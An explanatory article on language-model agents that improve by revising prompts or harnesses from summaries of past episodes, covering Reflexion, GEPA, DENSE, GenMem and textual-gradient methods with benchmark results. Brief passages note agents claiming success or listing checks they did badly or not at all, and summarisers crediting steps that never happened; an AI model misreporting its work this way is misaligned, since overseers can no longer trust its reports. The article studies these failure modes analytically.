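# Summaries of past episodes as feedback for agents that revise their own prompts

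## How an agent improves by revising its own prompt

A language-model agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task over many steps. The model reads the task and proposes an action, such as running a command, searching a website or editing a file. Ordinary code executes the action and returns the result to the model, which then proposes the next action. This repeats until the model marks the task as finished or the agent reaches a limit on time or money. Such agents repair software, answer research questions and handle customer requests.

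Most agents begin every task from the same starting point. An agent that lost an hour yesterday to a misleading error message will lose an hour to it again today unless something in the system has changed. Training can change the system by adjusting the model's weights, the learned numbers inside it. Another method, which takes less compute, leaves the weights alone and changes text. A language model reads the records of recent attempts, condenses them into a short summary, and uses the summary to rewrite the agent's instructions or code.

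### The parts of an agent

The prompt is the text that the model receives before it starts work: its role, its rules, advice about tools, perhaps some worked examples. Around the model sits the harness, which Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Harness*, define as the code that determines what the model stores, retrieves and sees. They cite a case in which a different harness around the same model produced a sixfold gap in performance on one benchmark. (Engineers also speak of an "evaluation harness", meaning the software that runs and grades tests. That is a separate thing.)

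An episode is one complete attempt at a task, from the first observation to the outcome. The trace is the full record of its prompts, reasoning, actions, tool outputs and errors. Papers also call the attempt a "rollout" and the record a "trajectory" or "transcript". A trace can be misleading about how the episode ended. In an example from Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a flight-booking agent may end by saying that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database.

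A grader scores the episode. The grader may be code that runs tests, another language model with a marking scheme, or a person. Scores are noisy because a model's outputs vary from run to run. Anthropic calculates that an agent that succeeds on 75% of attempts will pass three in a row only about 42% of the time. One failed episode is therefore weak evidence that the prompt needs fixing.

### Why new text changes behaviour

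A model's output depends on its weights and the text it is given. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for revising prompts from feedback that holds the weights fixed and searches over prompts. One of these prompts tells a question-answering system how to write the second of its two search queries. It started as a single line: "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query." The revised version runs to hundreds of words. It explains that the first search usually covers one entity and that the missing document often concerns something broader. For example, if the first document gives the population of a small parish but the question asks about the wider region, the second query should target the region. The model could presumably have written such a query before the revision, but its prompt didn't explain when to do so.

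*Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) points out that revising the harness avoids retraining and extra copies of the weights, and that it works on proprietary models available only through an API. Traces are also convenient evidence for these revisions because, as Agrawal and colleagues observe, they are already natural language, down to the compiler's error messages, and language models can read them directly. Reinforcement learning from a bare pass-or-fail reward reduces each trace to one number, so a near miss may get the same zero as a program that never compiled.

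Editing other parts of an agent can help more than editing its prompt. In *Agentic Harness Engineering*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a loop to revise a coding agent's whole harness, then tested the evolved parts separately. The tools, the long-term memory and the middleware (code that controls context and recovery) each improved results on their own, but the system prompt made them worse. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026) groups methods that rewrite prompts with methods that rewrite agent code, since both leave the weights frozen. The notation below also treats them together, using p for the prompt or whatever larger program the loop is allowed to edit.

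### The loop and its notation

| Step | What happens | Notation | What performs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run | The agent attempts a task using its current prompt | p | The acting model proposes actions; code executes them |
| Record | The system saves the trace and a grader scores the episode | τ, r | Code, though a model or a person may grade |
| Summarise | A summariser condenses trace and score into a shorter text | S = σ(τ, r) | Usually a language model, sometimes a parser |
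| Revise | The revising model reads the old prompt and the summary and writes a new prompt | p′ = U(p, S) | A language model |
| Rerun | The agent works with the new prompt and the system compares scores | r′ | The acting model again; code keeps or discards p′ |

With several episodes, U receives a batch of summaries S₁, …, Sₙ. When a language model carries out σ or U, the same input can produce different outputs, so one trace can yield different summaries. The aim is to raise J(p), the expected score of prompt p over the whole range of tasks the agent will meet. A revision p′ is worth keeping when J(p′) > J(p), but the observed scores only estimate J.

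In this basic loop, the revising model receives only S, not τ. If two episodes fail for different reasons but σ produces the same summary for both, U cannot distinguish them. Passing on the complete record is equivalent to choosing a σ that changes nothing, so that S = (τ, r). Comparing summaries with full traces therefore means comparing two choices of σ.

Systems divide the work in different ways. Lin and colleagues use GPT-5.4 in three roles: a Code Agent attempts the tasks, an Agent Debugger reads the traces and writes reports, and an Evolve Agent edits the harness. Ordinary code runs every task at least twice, converts the traces to a standard format, compares what the last round's edits were supposed to fix with what they did fix, and reverts the edits that failed. In *From Noisy Traces to Root Causes* (2026), code also does part of the summarising. The system inspects one pilot trace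 to work out the log format, then generates a Python parser that extracts the key signals from all the other traces.

Designs also differ in whether the revising model can see the original trace. In *EnactOpt* (2026), which revises harnesses for embodied agents, one model call diagnoses each decision in the episode. A summariser then condenses the diagnoses without seeing the raw trace, and the revising model reads only the condensed version. The paper acknowledges that the summary may lose information, and that citing step 12 in a diagnosis does not verify the claim made about that step. Lin and colleagues also write reports, but they keep the original traces in files alongside them so that the Evolve Agent can check a claim.

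### Why designers compress

The most obvious reason to summarize past episodes is that the full records can be too long for a model to read at once. Language models process text as tokens, fragments that average a little less than an English word, and each model has a limit on how many it can accept. Lee and colleagues report that, in their settings, running one candidate harness over a set of tasks can produce up to ten million tokens of diagnostic material, covering many episodes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* documentation gives a maximum input of 922,000 tokens, less than a tenth of that amount. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page lists context windows of one million tokens for its larger models and 200,000 for the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

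Summaries can also reduce the cost of revising a prompt. At the $8 per million input tokens listed on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page, reading ten million tokens once costs $80. A typical Meta-Harness search evaluates about 60 candidates, so a revising model that read ten million tokens for each could cost $4,800 in input tokens alone. By contrast, Lee and colleagues estimate GEPA's feedback at about 8,000 tokens per evaluation, or about six cents at the same price. The saving is smaller than these figures suggest, because a model has to read the trace to write the summary. But the designer can give that first reading to a cheaper model (Haiku 4.5 costs $1 per million input tokens) and avoid having the expensive one reread old episodes in every round.

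Much of the material is also repetitive. *Reducing Cost of LLM Agents with Trajectory Reduction* (2025) sorts the waste into information that is useless, redundant, or expired because the step it served is over. In traces from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs with tests, *TraceLite* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that 41.75% of tool outputs overlapped with another output in the same trace. This figure counts any shared line, and the median overlap between pairs was only 5.9%, so it overstates how much a designer could delete. The split of tool calls is more informative, with 69.59% used to find the relevant code and 2.51% to edit it. Failures also repeat across episodes, so *From Noisy Traces to Root Causes* selects a few diverse traces for the revising model and drops the rest.

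Lin and colleagues report averages of 461,000 to 679,000 tokens per attempt on SWE-bench Verified, depending on the harness. The log of an attempt is much shorter than that, because these totals include the tokens in every call to the model, and an agent normally resends its history with each call.

A model can miss important details in a record even when the whole record fits in its context window. One decisive line, such as a wrong path or an ignored warning, may be buried in thousands of lines of routine output. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) notes that reasoning degrades well before the window is full, because the model has to attend to a long history with little signal in it. A good summary would put the decisive line at the top, but the summariser has to find it in the same long record, with no guarantee of success. Lee and colleagues call compression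 a "pragmatic scalability choice" and deny that its popularity shows the discarded detail to be worthless. That seems right, since the reasons above concern only what is practical or convenient to read and don't establish that a summary contains what a revision needs.

### Continuing, retrying and revising

Researchers write summaries of agent episodes for three purposes, and results from one often turn up as evidence for another.

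Suppose a coding agent has to fix a date bug in a project that contains two copies of the same file, and it edits the copy that the tests never load. If the agent is still working and its context window is nearly full, it needs a summary of which file it changed, which tests still fail, and what it meant to try next. If the episode is over and the agent will attempt the same bug again, the useful note is that the tests load the other copy. Neither the summary nor the note helps with later bugs in other projects, but a rule in the prompt might, such as checking which copy of a file the tests import before editing it.

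Engineers call the first use compaction. Anthropic's *Compaction* documentation describes it as automatically summarising older context when a conversation approaches the window limit. Many of the careful measurements of summaries come from this setting. In *CompactionRL*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) kept the acting model fixed and changed only the model that wrote the mid-episode summaries. Success on SWE-bench Verified ranged from 49.0% with the worst summariser to 55.5% with the best. That is a gap of thirteen tasks on the 200-task sample they describe, and run-to-run variation could account for some of it. They attribute the effect to omissions, saying that a capable agent goes wrong after a summary leaves out a file path or an error message. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) adds that the agent cannot detect such errors from the compacted text alone.

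These findings show that the quality of a summary matters to whatever reads it next. They do not necessarily apply to prompt revision, and one of the *TraceLite* experiments shows why. Xiao and colleagues gave an agent the location of the relevant code without the search that had led to it. The agent solved 78 of 100 tasks, against 77 with the full history, and used 30% fewer input tokens. The agent did not need the search history to finish the repair, but explaining a failure may require that history, since a bad search may be the reason the agent failed.

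The evidence on cost does not transfer well to summaries of past episodes either. *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting* (2026) cites a measurement by Weinberger and Hozez in which removing 38% of tool-output tokens coincided with a 6.8% higher bill. The paper itself studies two ways that deletion during an episode can add to costs. The agent may fetch the deleted output again, and the altered history may no longer match the provider's discounted cache. A summary written after the episode causes neither problem for the agent that produced the trace.

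In Reflexion, an early and influential method, an agent writes itself a note after each failure and then retries the same task. It is easy to overestimate how much the notes help, because an agent with an even chance on each independent attempt will solve a task at least once in three tries 87.5% of the time without learning anything. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 108 methods, therefore separates same-task improvement from the effect of extra attempts and from evidence that a stored lesson helps on unseen tasks. The survey also points out that passing tests shows only that a patch works under those tests, and that the lesson drawn from the patch may still be an overgeneralisation that harms later work.

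An agent needs the most from a summary when it revises its prompt for future tasks. The summary must include enough detail to support a diagnosis, and the diagnosis must hold beyond that episode. This can fail if, for example, the agent with two copies of a file opened the wrong one at step 6 and the tests failed at step 40.

- What does the summary lose? If step 6 is missing, the revising model cannot recover it from S, however capable it is.
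- Does blame fall in the right place? A summary may keep every step and still fault the test command at step 40, where the error appeared, and the new prompt will then contain advice about running tests.
- Does the summary surface the real cause, the earliest decision or component whose correction would have prevented the failure? It may correctly fault the edit and never mention that the search results listed both copies and that the prompt gave no rule for choosing between them. The likely revision is then an instruction to edit more carefully, and the agent will open the wrong copy again.

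## Summarising a single episode

### Reflexion

In 2023, Shinn, Cassano and colleagues introduced Reflexion, the note-and-retry method mentioned earlier. A language model called the actor attempts the task, and an evaluator scores the attempt. A self-reflection model then reads the trace, the score and any earlier reflections, and writes a short paragraph on what went wrong and what to try next.

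The system adds this paragraph to a memory that holds the last one to three reflections, depending on the task. When the agent retries the task, it starts over with those reflections in its prompt. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, it no longer sees the trace of its previous attempt. If it spent that attempt searching drawers for a mug that was on the desk, it can learn from the mistake only through a reflection such as "I should look on open surfaces before opening drawers."

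The evaluator varies with the task. In ALFWorld, it combines the simulator's success signal with a hand-written rule, which ends an attempt if the agent gets the same response to the same action more than three times or takes more than 30 actions. For HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, it compares the agent's answer with the answer key. For programming problems, the model writes its own tests and runs them.

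Shinn and colleagues' original results come from models of the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generation. In ALFWorld, the agent with reflections completed 130 of 134 tasks within twelve attempts. An agent that retried without reflections stopped improving after six or seven attempts, about 22 percentage points lower, so extra attempts alone do not explain the gain. On HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, GPT-4's score rose from 80.1% to 91.0%. On MBPP, a similar set, its score fell from 80.1% to 77.1%, apparently because the model's own tests passed many more wrong programs there. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, reflections brought no clear improvement, and the experiment ended after four attempts.

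Later figures for Reflexion are quite different. *GENMEM* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) lists it at 42.7% on ALFWorld, against 31.2% for an agent without reflections, and at 28.8% on WebShop, against 19.5%. The benefit of reflections evidently depends on the model and the set-up.

Two smaller experiments from 2023 isolate the effect of the written reflection. On HotpotQA, an agent that saw its last trace and a reflection scored 8 points higher than one that saw only the trace. GPT-4 solved 60% of 50 hard HumanEval problems translated into Rust. It still solved 60% when it received only test results, and 68% when it also received a reflection, a difference of four problems. Neither experiment checked whether the reflections were true, and some of those in Reflexion's logs were false.

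### Events, diagnosis and advice

A reflection can contain a neutral account of what happened, a diagnosis of why the attempt failed, and advice for next time. A single sentence often combines all three, which makes it hard to tell how much of it comes from the trace. In a constructed example, an agent has to report the total value of a shop's refunds for March, in dollars.

1. The agent requests the March refunds. The server returns 50 records and the field `next_page: 2`. Three of the records are in euros.
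2. The agent adds the 50 amounts and gets 4,310.
3. The agent writes "$4,310" in the report and marks the task as finished.
4. The grader gives a score of 0 without revealing the correct total.

| Content | Example | What it adds | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral account | The agent requested the March refunds and received 50 records, three of them in euros, with `next_page: 2`. It added the 50 amounts and reported $4,310. Score: 0. | Nothing beyond the trace | That the omitted details do not matter |
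| Diagnosis | The total was wrong because the agent read only the first page of results. | A cause | That page 2 held more March refunds, and that reading it would have corrected the total |
| Advice | Before adding up a list, request further pages until there are none left. | A rule for later episodes | That the diagnosis is right, that later tasks involve paged lists, and that the extra requests are worth their cost |

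The diagnosis is plausible, but the trace does not establish it, because the agent never opened page 2. It may also be incomplete, because it leaves out the euro records. An agent that read every page would still have added euros to dollars and could have scored 0 again. A revising model given the neutral account could notice both problems.

Even a neutral account requires a choice about which details matter. "The agent retrieved the March refunds and reported a total of $4,310. Score: 0" contains no diagnosis or advice, but it omits both clues, and the words "the March refunds" suggest that the agent had all of them.

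A reader can check a neutral account against the trace τ. A diagnosis is a claim that the score r would have been higher if the agent had acted differently at some step, but nobody ran that episode. Advice is a prediction about J, the expected score over future tasks. Each therefore needs more evidence than the one before, and a single failed trace provides good evidence only for the neutral account.

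As a control in *DENSE*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) had a model write advice from the task description alone, without a trace of any episode. The advice contained a strategy, a list of likely risks and a checklist for the agent. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, GPT-5.5's pass rate rose only from 68.5% on its first attempt to 69.3% with the advice, while MiniMax-M2.7's fell from 44.6% to 41.2%. Sensible general advice did not help these agents much, so if advice from a summary helps them, the help probably comes from what the summariser found in the episode.

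### Replacing the diagnosis with facts

In *Skill-Pro*, Mi, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested giving a revising model facts instead of a diagnosis. Their system keeps a small pool of skills, short written procedures with conditions for starting and stopping. After each batch of episodes, a model reads a skill, a trace and its reward, identifies a root cause, and suggests changes to the skill. Another model call combines the suggestions and proposes revised skills. A numerical check then accepts a revision only if it would make the agent's model more likely to choose moves that went well in past episodes.

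For the comparison, Mi and colleagues replaced the diagnosis and suggestions with a summary. They told the summariser to describe only observable events, without explaining the outcome or giving advice, so the revising model had to work out for itself what to change. The agent played Mastermind, a game in which the player guesses a hidden four-digit code and learns after each guess how many digits are correct and how many of those are in the right place. The agent ran on Gemma-2-9B, a small open model whose context window was too short for the raw traces.

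| What the system did | Average reward per game | Share of stored skills used in testing | Proposed revisions that passed the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Played without skills | 0.388 | – | – |
| Kept its initial skills unrevised | 0.482 | 56.3% | – |
| Revised skills from facts-only summaries | 0.530 | 30.6% | 41.5% |
| Revised skills from diagnosis and suggestions | 0.606 | 92.5% | 59.5% |

The diagnostic version did best on every measure, but its advantage in reward is less certain than its advantage in skill use. Rewards varied a lot from game to game, with standard deviations of 0.234 for the diagnostic version and 0.184 for the facts-only one. If those figures cover 50 games each, as in the main experiments, the 0.076 gap in reward is a little under two standard errors. The facts-only summaries may have helped somewhat too, since they scored higher than the unrevised skills, but that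 gap is smaller.

The experiment removed diagnosis and advice together, so we can't tell which one mattered. One published example also raises doubts about the summaries. In that game, the agent submitted an old guess four times. The game rejected the first three repeats and ended on the fourth, with the code still unsolved and a reward of 0.75. The facts-only summary doesn't mention the repeated guesses and contains the false sentence "The player guessed the code on their 10th turn."

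The diagnosis of the same trace correctly identifies the repeated guesses and attributes them to a failure to track past moves. The advice is to keep a list of earlier guesses and check each new one against it. The agent's prompt template already included a rule against repeating a guess, so the advice adds a procedure for following that rule. A revising model could perhaps have come up with the procedure from one accurate sentence about four repeated guesses. This example therefore compares a good diagnosis with a bad account. A more informative experiment would give every version the same accurate account, add a diagnosis to some, and add both a diagnosis and advice to others.

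### Formats that protect particular details

Several systems from 2026 replace the free paragraph with a format that forces the summariser to keep certain things.

Summaries lose exact text most easily. A summariser that turns a command into "the agent queried the database" has dropped the arguments, and a single wrong character in an argument may be why the command failed. *CyberEvolver* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in a system that revises agents for security tests. The summariser works through the trace in windows of ten steps, which are meant to keep important details from getting lost in a long trace. For each window, it also reads the previous window's summary so that it can follow a chain of events across the boundary.

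Within a window, the summariser copies every action exactly, along with details such as version numbers and memory addresses. It condenses only repetitive reasoning and observations that carry little information. When an output is too structured to paraphrase, such as a long stack trace, the model writes a placeholder, which ordinary code later replaces with the original text. The code restores at most three observations per trace. This is a neat division of labour because the model only has to recognise that an output matters, not reproduce it. But the code can't restore an output that the model fails to flag, and a model that reads step 4 without having seen step 27 may not know that a dull line of output will matter later.

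Fan and colleagues report that their full system solved on average 13.6 percentage points more targets than sixteen attempts by the unrevised agent. The summariser, the diagnosis, the edits and the search procedure changed together, so the result provides little evidence about the value of copying actions or restoring observations.

Another common loss is the difference between a result that the agent checked and one that it merely produced. In DENSE, the summariser has to describe "the shortest path that actually worked" and leave out the search that led to it. Liu and colleagues make an exception for tests and other checks, which must stay in the summary, because an agent that follows a shortened procedure without its checks may deliver a wrong result and not notice. Their format also has separate places for different kinds of information:

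- Key values are results that a later action in the trace confirmed. The summariser lists any other result as unverified, under open issues.
- Dead ends are failed approaches that another attempt might repeat, such as calling a program that is not installed. Typing errors that the agent fixed at once do not count.
- Critical order covers steps that must come before others, such as making a copy of a file before overwriting it.

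One of their examples is a task with two outputs, a total in one file and a bar chart in another. The agent writes the total, reopens the file and sees the number 30. It then tries three plotting tools, but none is available. The summary can cover the total briefly, giving 30 as a confirmed value. It needs more detail about the chart, because on the next attempt the agent has to know which tools are missing and that the chart does not exist yet.

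The rule about confirmed values is weaker than it looks, because the instructions count rereading a file as verification, and rereading shows only that the file contains what the agent wrote. The agent in the refund example could have satisfied the rule by reopening its report and seeing $4,310. The summariser in DENSE also never sees the final score, because Liu and colleagues designed it for settings where no score exists. Its label of "complete" therefore shows only that the subtask looks complete in the trace.

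DENSE builds these summaries into a tree. It groups steps into subtasks, merges repeated attempts within each subtask, and closes an early problem if later steps show evidence of a fix. An agent then retries the same task with the result in its prompt. In three runs of each task, GPT-5.5 passed 183 of 267 first attempts and 202 of 267 retries with DENSE. It passed 194 retries when a single summary of the whole trace replaced the tree, and 193 when the tree was kept but attempts weren't merged and problems weren't closed. These comparisons give the structure some support, although the differences are only eight and nine runs. They don't test the fields, since no version drops the verification steps, for instance, or mixes confirmed and unconfirmed values.

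One of their cases shows the difference between helping a retry and revising a prompt. The agent had to recover a password and save it to a file. On its first attempt it found two fragments and kept searching. The DENSE summary joined the fragments and listed the missing file as an open issue, and the next agent finished in three tool calls. Agents with the other kinds of feedback made 25 to 47 calls and never wrote the file. But the summary contained the answer, which is useless on other tasks. A lesson for the prompt would be something like "save a candidate answer as soon as it meets the stated requirements".

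The format in GenMem addresses the risk that a summariser may describe a procedure that never took place. If a model answers a trivia question correctly at once, without searching, a summary might credit it with identifying the people involved and checking two sources, because a careful agent would have done so. Jiang and colleagues tell their summariser to mark such a run as low-evidence instead. The summary has to list the steps in order, name the decisive ones, and record the evidence or calculation visible in the trace. Separate fields hold the signs of success, the signs of failure and any notes on thin evidence.

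The system also labels each episode as a success, a failure or unverified. In interactive tasks, the label "success" requires a signal from the environment, not just the agent's own claim. Jiang and colleagues also make the agent's traces easier to summarise by instructing it to write down the evidence it used and the checks it made before it gives a final answer. This gives the summariser more information, but it is still the agent's own account, and the agent can list a check that it did badly or not at all.

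Some fields can lead the summariser to invent details, even though the format is supposed to prevent this. For a correct run, the summariser has to fill in the failure field with "realistic residual risks", which did not occur. For a failed run, it has to explain where the attempt probably went wrong. The format therefore mixes observations with diagnosis, and readers can tell them apart only by the field names.

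GenMem tested its components on 200 questions. The full system averaged 49.5% accuracy, against 46.5% when it could not update its stored experience and 41.0% when it had no stored experience. The memory seems useful, but every variant with a memory used the same summary format, so it is unknown whether the low-evidence mark contributes. The case for the fields in GenMem and DENSE therefore rests mostly on how sensible they seem.

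### Successful episodes

Reflexion writes notes only after failures, but a successful episode can also hold useful lessons. The agent may have found a reliable method, recovered from an error, or reached the goal inefficiently. *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* (Fang, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at IBM Research that handles these cases differently. A model reads the trace, identifies which decisions led to the outcome, and writes tips for later tasks.

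The examples involve online shopping. If an agent checks the cart, address and payment method before placing an order, and everything works without problems, the system writes a strategy tip to make those checks. If the order fails because there is no payment method and the agent then adds one, the system writes a recovery tip that describes the error and the fix. If the agent empties a cart by removing items one at a time, the system writes an optimisation tip to use the single command that clears the cart. Each tip includes steps, a description of when it applies, and a reference to the trace it came from.

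A successful episode still needs a diagnosis. A strategy tip is based on the assumption that the checks contributed to the success, but the order might have gone through without them. A recovery tip has better support, because the trace contains both the failure and the action that preceded the successful retry. An optimisation tip requires knowledge from outside the agent's actions. If the agent never used the command that clears the cart, the summariser has to get it from the documentation or prior knowledge, and the trace doesn't show that it would have worked.

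Fang and colleagues tested the tips in March 2026 on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 both acted as the agent and wrote the tips. The tips came from the training and development tasks, and the main test compared the agent with and without them on tasks that the system had not seen. AppWorld groups its tasks into scenarios, usually with three variants of one task, and an agent completes a scenario only if it passes every variant.

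| Tips drawn from | How the system chose tips for a new task | Tasks passed | Scenarios completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tips | – | 69.6% | 50.0% |
| Parts of a task | A model selected them | 73.2% | 64.3% |
| Parts of a task | Text similarity of at least 0.6 | 73.8% | 57.1% |
| Whole tasks | Text similarity of at least 0.6 | 72.0% | 62.5% |
| Whole tasks | Text similarity of at least 0.5 | 70.2% | 57.1% |
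| Whole tasks | Text similarity of at least 0.5, three closest only | 66.7% | 48.2% |

Most set-ups improved on the baseline, and the gains were larger for scenarios than for single tasks. Fang and colleagues take this to mean that tips make an agent more consistent. On the hardest tasks, the model-selected tips raised scenario completion from 19.1% to 47.6%, or from 4 to 10 of 21 scenarios. This is a large rise, but it rests on six scenarios, and the results have no error bars.

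The set-up in the last row of the table drew on the same kind of whole-task tips as the two rows above it, but did worse than using no tips. A useful summary of one episode can still lower an agent's score if the agent receives it at the wrong time or without other summaries it needs.

Fang and colleagues do not report results for strategy, recovery and optimisation tips separately, so the experiment cannot show whether successful episodes were as informative as failures. One result suggests that more advice is not always better. The agent passed all of the easiest training tasks without tips but 94.4% of them with tips, even though some of the tips came from those same tasks.

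## From many episodes to one prompt revision

Because a single failure can be a fluke, most systems collect several episodes before they edit a prompt. This makes revision harder, because the model has to read feedback S₁, …, Sₙ from different tasks, identify which failures the prompt could have prevented, and write a single new prompt for all later tasks.

### Textual gradients

The first methods for revising a prompt from many episodes borrowed their procedure from neural network training. Training measures the network's error on a batch of examples and calculates the gradient, which is how the error would change if each weight rose slightly. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error. In 2023, Pryzant and colleagues applied this idea to prompts with ProTeGi. A language model criticises the prompt's mistakes on a minibatch (a handful of examples), and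 this criticism, which they called a textual gradient, guides the rewrite. TextGrad, which Yuksekgonul and colleagues introduced in 2024, passes such criticism backwards through systems with several components.

Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, break the procedure into three requests to a model. The first asks how the answer should change to earn a better evaluation, and the second asks how the prompt should change to produce such an answer. The third asks for the rewritten prompt. The corresponding step in training is

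p′ = p − α · ∂L/∂p

where L is the error, ∂L/∂p is the gradient and α sets the size of the step. Training adds up the gradients from several examples. Textual methods join the criticisms end to end instead, and *How to Auto-optimize Prompts for Domain Tasks?* (2025) describes accumulating criticisms from earlier rounds in the same way.

Both procedures trace an error back to something adjustable, adjust it and repeat, but criticisms lack the properties that make gradients useful. A criticism has no magnitude, and Melcer and colleagues note that α has no definition for text. The criticism "Handle currencies properly" might lead to one extra clause or a new page of instructions. *Local Prompt Optimization* (2025) adds that a textual gradient doesn't specify which part of the prompt to change, and has the model mark the words that need editing before it rewrites them. For a smooth error function,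 a small enough step against the gradient reduces the error on the batch, but no edit to a prompt, however small, is guaranteed to do so.

Melcer and colleagues also tested directly whether the feedback behaves like a gradient, in which case training on wrong answers should ruin a prompt. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to revise prompts for science questions, logic puzzles and arithmetic problems, and in some runs they replaced the correct answers in the feedback with wrong ones. The wrong answers caused no significant loss of accuracy on any of the three sets. Their larger tests, with 30 runs per condition, had a 79% chance of detecting a large effect, so they could have missed a smaller one. Removing the answers altogether did reduce accuracy on the logic puzzles.

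Their explanation is that the revisions mostly add general instructions, such as to reason step by step or to keep answers within a length limit, and rarely include a lesson from any particular question. A prompt can therefore improve after a round of feedback even if the revision uses little from the specific failures in that round.

OPRO, which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses earlier prompts and their scores to guide new proposals (Chen, Wang and Chen, 2026, *AdaGEPA*). The scores show which prompts did better, but OPRO uses no criticism, so the revising model has to infer the reasons.

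### GEPA step by step

GEPA keeps the written feedback and adds an evolutionary search. It maintains a pool of candidates, makes new ones by revising old ones, and tests each before adding it. The system under revision may have several modules, each a model call with its own prompt, and a candidate is a complete set of these prompts. Agrawal and colleagues divide the available tasks into a feedback set, which supplies material for revisions, and a validation set, which ranks the candidates. The search starts with one candidate, scored on every validation task, and then repeats these steps:

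1. Choose a parent from the pool, using the selection rule described below.
2. Choose one module of the parent. The modules take turns.
3. Run the parent on a minibatch of three tasks from the feedback set. Save the module's inputs, outputs and reasoning, along with the score and any text from the evaluator.
4. Give this material and the module's current prompt to a language model, which works out what went right or wrong and writes a new prompt for the module.
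5. Run the revised candidate on the same three tasks. Discard it unless its average score is higher than the parent's.
6. Score a surviving candidate on every validation task and add it to the pool.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the candidate with the best average on the validation set.

The evaluator's text in step 3 often contains more information than the score. For HotpotQA, it lists the relevant documents the system has not yet found. For IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, it lists which constraints the answer met and which it broke. In step 4, the model also receives an instruction to copy niche facts about the task into the new prompt, because the agent may not have them later. The model that writes the edit reads the trace directly, without a separate summariser, so it can see the module's actual output.

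The rotation in step 2 is a crude form of credit assignment. If the first search query caused the failure but the answer-writing module's prompt is next in the rotation, the model has to revise a prompt that may have nothing wrong with it. The acceptance test in step 5 should catch some useless edits, though a test on three tasks is noisy.

GEPA spends most of its budget on validation. On HotpotQA, each accepted revision takes 306 attempts, one on each of the 300 validation tasks plus three each for the parent and the revision on the minibatch. The budget of 6,871 attempts therefore allows at most 21 accepted revisions.

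### Selecting a parent task by task

GEPA uses scores on individual tasks to choose the parent in step 1, because a prompt with a lower average may contain a lesson that the prompt with the highest average lacks. In this constructed example, an agent that writes refund reports has three candidate prompts. Tasks 1 to 3 involve lists that run over several pages, and task 4 involves mixed currencies.

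| Prompt | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Average | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "Read every page" | **0.9** | **0.8** | **0.8** | 0.3 | 0.70 | 75% |
| B: "Convert currencies before adding" | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | **0.9** | 0.55 | 25% |
| C: an older wording of A | 0.8 | **0.8** | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.65 | 0% |

GEPA first finds the best score on each task, shown in bold, and keeps every prompt that achieves at least one of these scores. It then removes any prompt that another one dominates, meaning the other is at least as good on every task and better on at least one. C ties for the best score on task 2 but is removed because A dominates it. GEPA picks a parent at random from the remaining prompts, called the Pareto set, with probability proportional to the number of tasks on which each prompt has the best score. Here A has the best score on three tasks and B on one.

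GEPA chooses B for revision a quarter of the time, whereas a search that always revised the prompt with the highest average score would never return to it. If the next minibatch includes a long list, the revised B may contain both rules. C has a higher average than B but no strength that A lacks.

Agrawal and colleagues tested the rule on four benchmarks with Qwen3 8B, a small open model. The unrevised prompts averaged 48.8%. Always revising the best candidate, a strategy similar to TextGrad's, raised the average to 54.9%, and keeping the four best, as ProTeGi does, raised it to 54.0%. Selecting from the Pareto set raised it to 61.3%. The rule is weaker when scores are noisy, because one lucky run on a hard task can put a poor prompt in the set.

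An optional step called Merge combines two candidates that share an ancestor and have improvements in different modules. It raised the average score on six benchmarks from 65.2% to 66.4% with GPT-4.1 Mini, but lowered it from 54.9% to 52.4% with Qwen3 8B.

### Results against reinforcement learning and MIPROv2

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with two main alternatives. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that samples a group of attempts at each task and adjusts the model's weights to favour those that scored above the group's average. MIPROv2 searches for a good combination of instructions and worked examples to put in the prompt. GRPO used 24,000 attempts on every benchmark, while GEPA's budget roughly matched MIPROv2's. These are the test scores for Qwen3 8B, in per cent:

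| Benchmark | Unrevised | GRPO | MIPROv2 | GEPA | Attempts used by GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.3 | 43.3 | 55.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| IFBench (precise instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 36.2 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| HoVer (checking claims) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 47.3 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (protecting private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 81.6 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 20.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
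| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 46.6 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 47.8 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

GEPA beat GRPO by six points on average with about a sixth of the attempts. GRPO led by six points on AIME-2025, but that test has only 30 problems, each attempted five times, so the lead amounts to about two problems. With GPT-4.1 Mini, GEPA raised the average score from 53.0% to 65.2%, while MIPROv2 reached 58.7% and TextGrad 59.1%. Running GEPA on all six benchmarks with that model cost $86.

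Some of GEPA's lead over GRPO may come from better information. On HotpotQA, GEPA's revising model received text naming the missing documents, while GRPO learned only from the score. TextGrad received the same evaluator text as GEPA, except for comments on individual modules, so its lower score is better evidence that GEPA's search procedure helps.

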